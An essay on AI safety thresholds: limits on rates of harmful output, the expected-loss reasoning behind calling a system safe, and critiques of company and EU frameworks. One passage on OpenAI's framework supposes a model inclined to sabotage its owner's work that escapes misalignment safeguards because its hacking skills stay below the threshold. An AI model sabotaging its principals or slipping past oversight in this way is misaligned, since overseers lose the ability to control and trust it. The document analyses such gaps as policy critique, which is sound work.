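A single limit on total damage would let a developer offset extra poison recipes by removing enough insults. Many people would reject that trade, however the two harms were weighted. They may also care about the largest possible disaster, not only the average damage, and consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths worse than one certain death. A regulator who agrees can set a separate limit for each severe harm. For the most severe harms, the required rate may be too low for testing to confirm, so the regulator would have to rely on restricting access or on other safeguards.

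### The costs of a wrong label

An assessor who wrongly calls a system safe exposes people to harm. Wrongly withholding that label may deprive them of a useful service, such as clear information for a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product, or send them to a more harmful system. Assistant A produces 164 harmful outputs a month with its filter on, so it doesn't deserve the label "reliably safe". But a regulator could still be wrong to ban it, because harmful outputs would rise to 4,100 a month if all its users moved to unfiltered Assistant B.

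Let *p* be the probability that a system's rate is above the limit. If wrongly calling it safe is *k* times as bad as wrongly withholding the label, calling it safe has the lower expected loss when *p* is below 1/(1 + *k*). The assessor should therefore call the system safe if *p* is below 10% when *k* is 9, or below 1% when *k* is 99.

The number of tests this requires depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. Suppose the only possibilities are a rate of 0.00003, three times the limit, and a rate of 0.000001, a tenth of it. If the assessor starts with a 20% probability for the higher rate, about 28,000 tests without a failure reduce it to 10%, and about 111,000 reduce it to 1%. If the initial probability is 80%, reducing it to 10% takes about 124,000 such tests.

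All these numbers are well below 300,000, mainly because the example excludes rates just above the limit, which are the hardest to detect. A developer and a regulator may also disagree about the initial probability, and the developer benefits from a low one. A fixed rule, such as requiring 300,000 tests without a failure, ignores the costs, but nobody can pass it by being optimistic. A regulator could keep the fixed rule for the label and use the estimated costs to decide what to do with systems that don't receive the label.

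### Thresholds in company and EU documents

AI companies mostly state their thresholds as capabilities. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of frontier capability that create new risks of severe harm, including biological and chemical capabilities. It defines two capability levels, High for systems that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for those that could introduce unprecedented new ones. The first version also had Low and Medium levels.

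Neither definition specifies a rate of harmful output. A model that could help someone make a weapon but refuses 99.99% of such requests may still have High capability, because a refusal doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge. This makes sense for a threshold that determines when a company needs to add protection, since refusals and filters may fail. The definitions do contain a comparison class. Whether a pathway is "existing" or "unprecedented" depends on what people could already do, including with other companies' models, so the same model could meet the Critical threshold in one year but not in another.

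OpenAI requires safeguards for systems that reach High capability, which assumes that a system can be dangerous without them and acceptable with them. This raises Vetter's question again, because someone has to decide how good the safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the second version, argues that the document isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't state a level of assurance. The objection seems right. A filter that stops 95% of harmful output and one that stops 99.7% would both meet a requirement to have safeguards, unless the requirement also sets a maximum rate of harmful output for the protected system or some equivalent standard.

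The same post expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cyber capabilities. Cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that comes from the model and not from its user. A model inclined to sabotage its owner's work could therefore avoid those safeguards if its hacking skills were below the threshold. The post adds that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

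A company can also change a label by changing which harms it tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through measures that include restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying and investigating misuse. Whether or not those measures work, the change did not alter any existing model's disposition to write propaganda.

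Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, explicitly used a comparison class. Its third safety level included models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. This threshold is based on what a model adds to other sources of information and, like OpenAI's, includes no rate. A weakness of any such baseline is that a model adds less as the other sources improve.

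The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more attention to what models tend to do. Romero and colleagues cite it as one of several sources that recommend considering propensities, and they built their battery of 28 propensities partly in response. A capability threshold doesn't distinguish a model that volunteers dangerous help from one that almost always refuses, so considering propensities is a step towards thresholds that reflect how often harm would occur. But the Code leaves developers to define their own risk tiers, so an assessor can't use it to decide whether a rate of 0.001 or 0.00001 is acceptable.

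A developer could combine the two approaches by using a capability threshold to decide which models need safeguards and a maximum rate of harmful output to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. For Assistant A, the capability threshold would apply to the model without its filter, and the maximum rate would apply to the service with the filter on. Publishing the maximum rate before testing would prevent the developer from choosing one that its system happens to meet.
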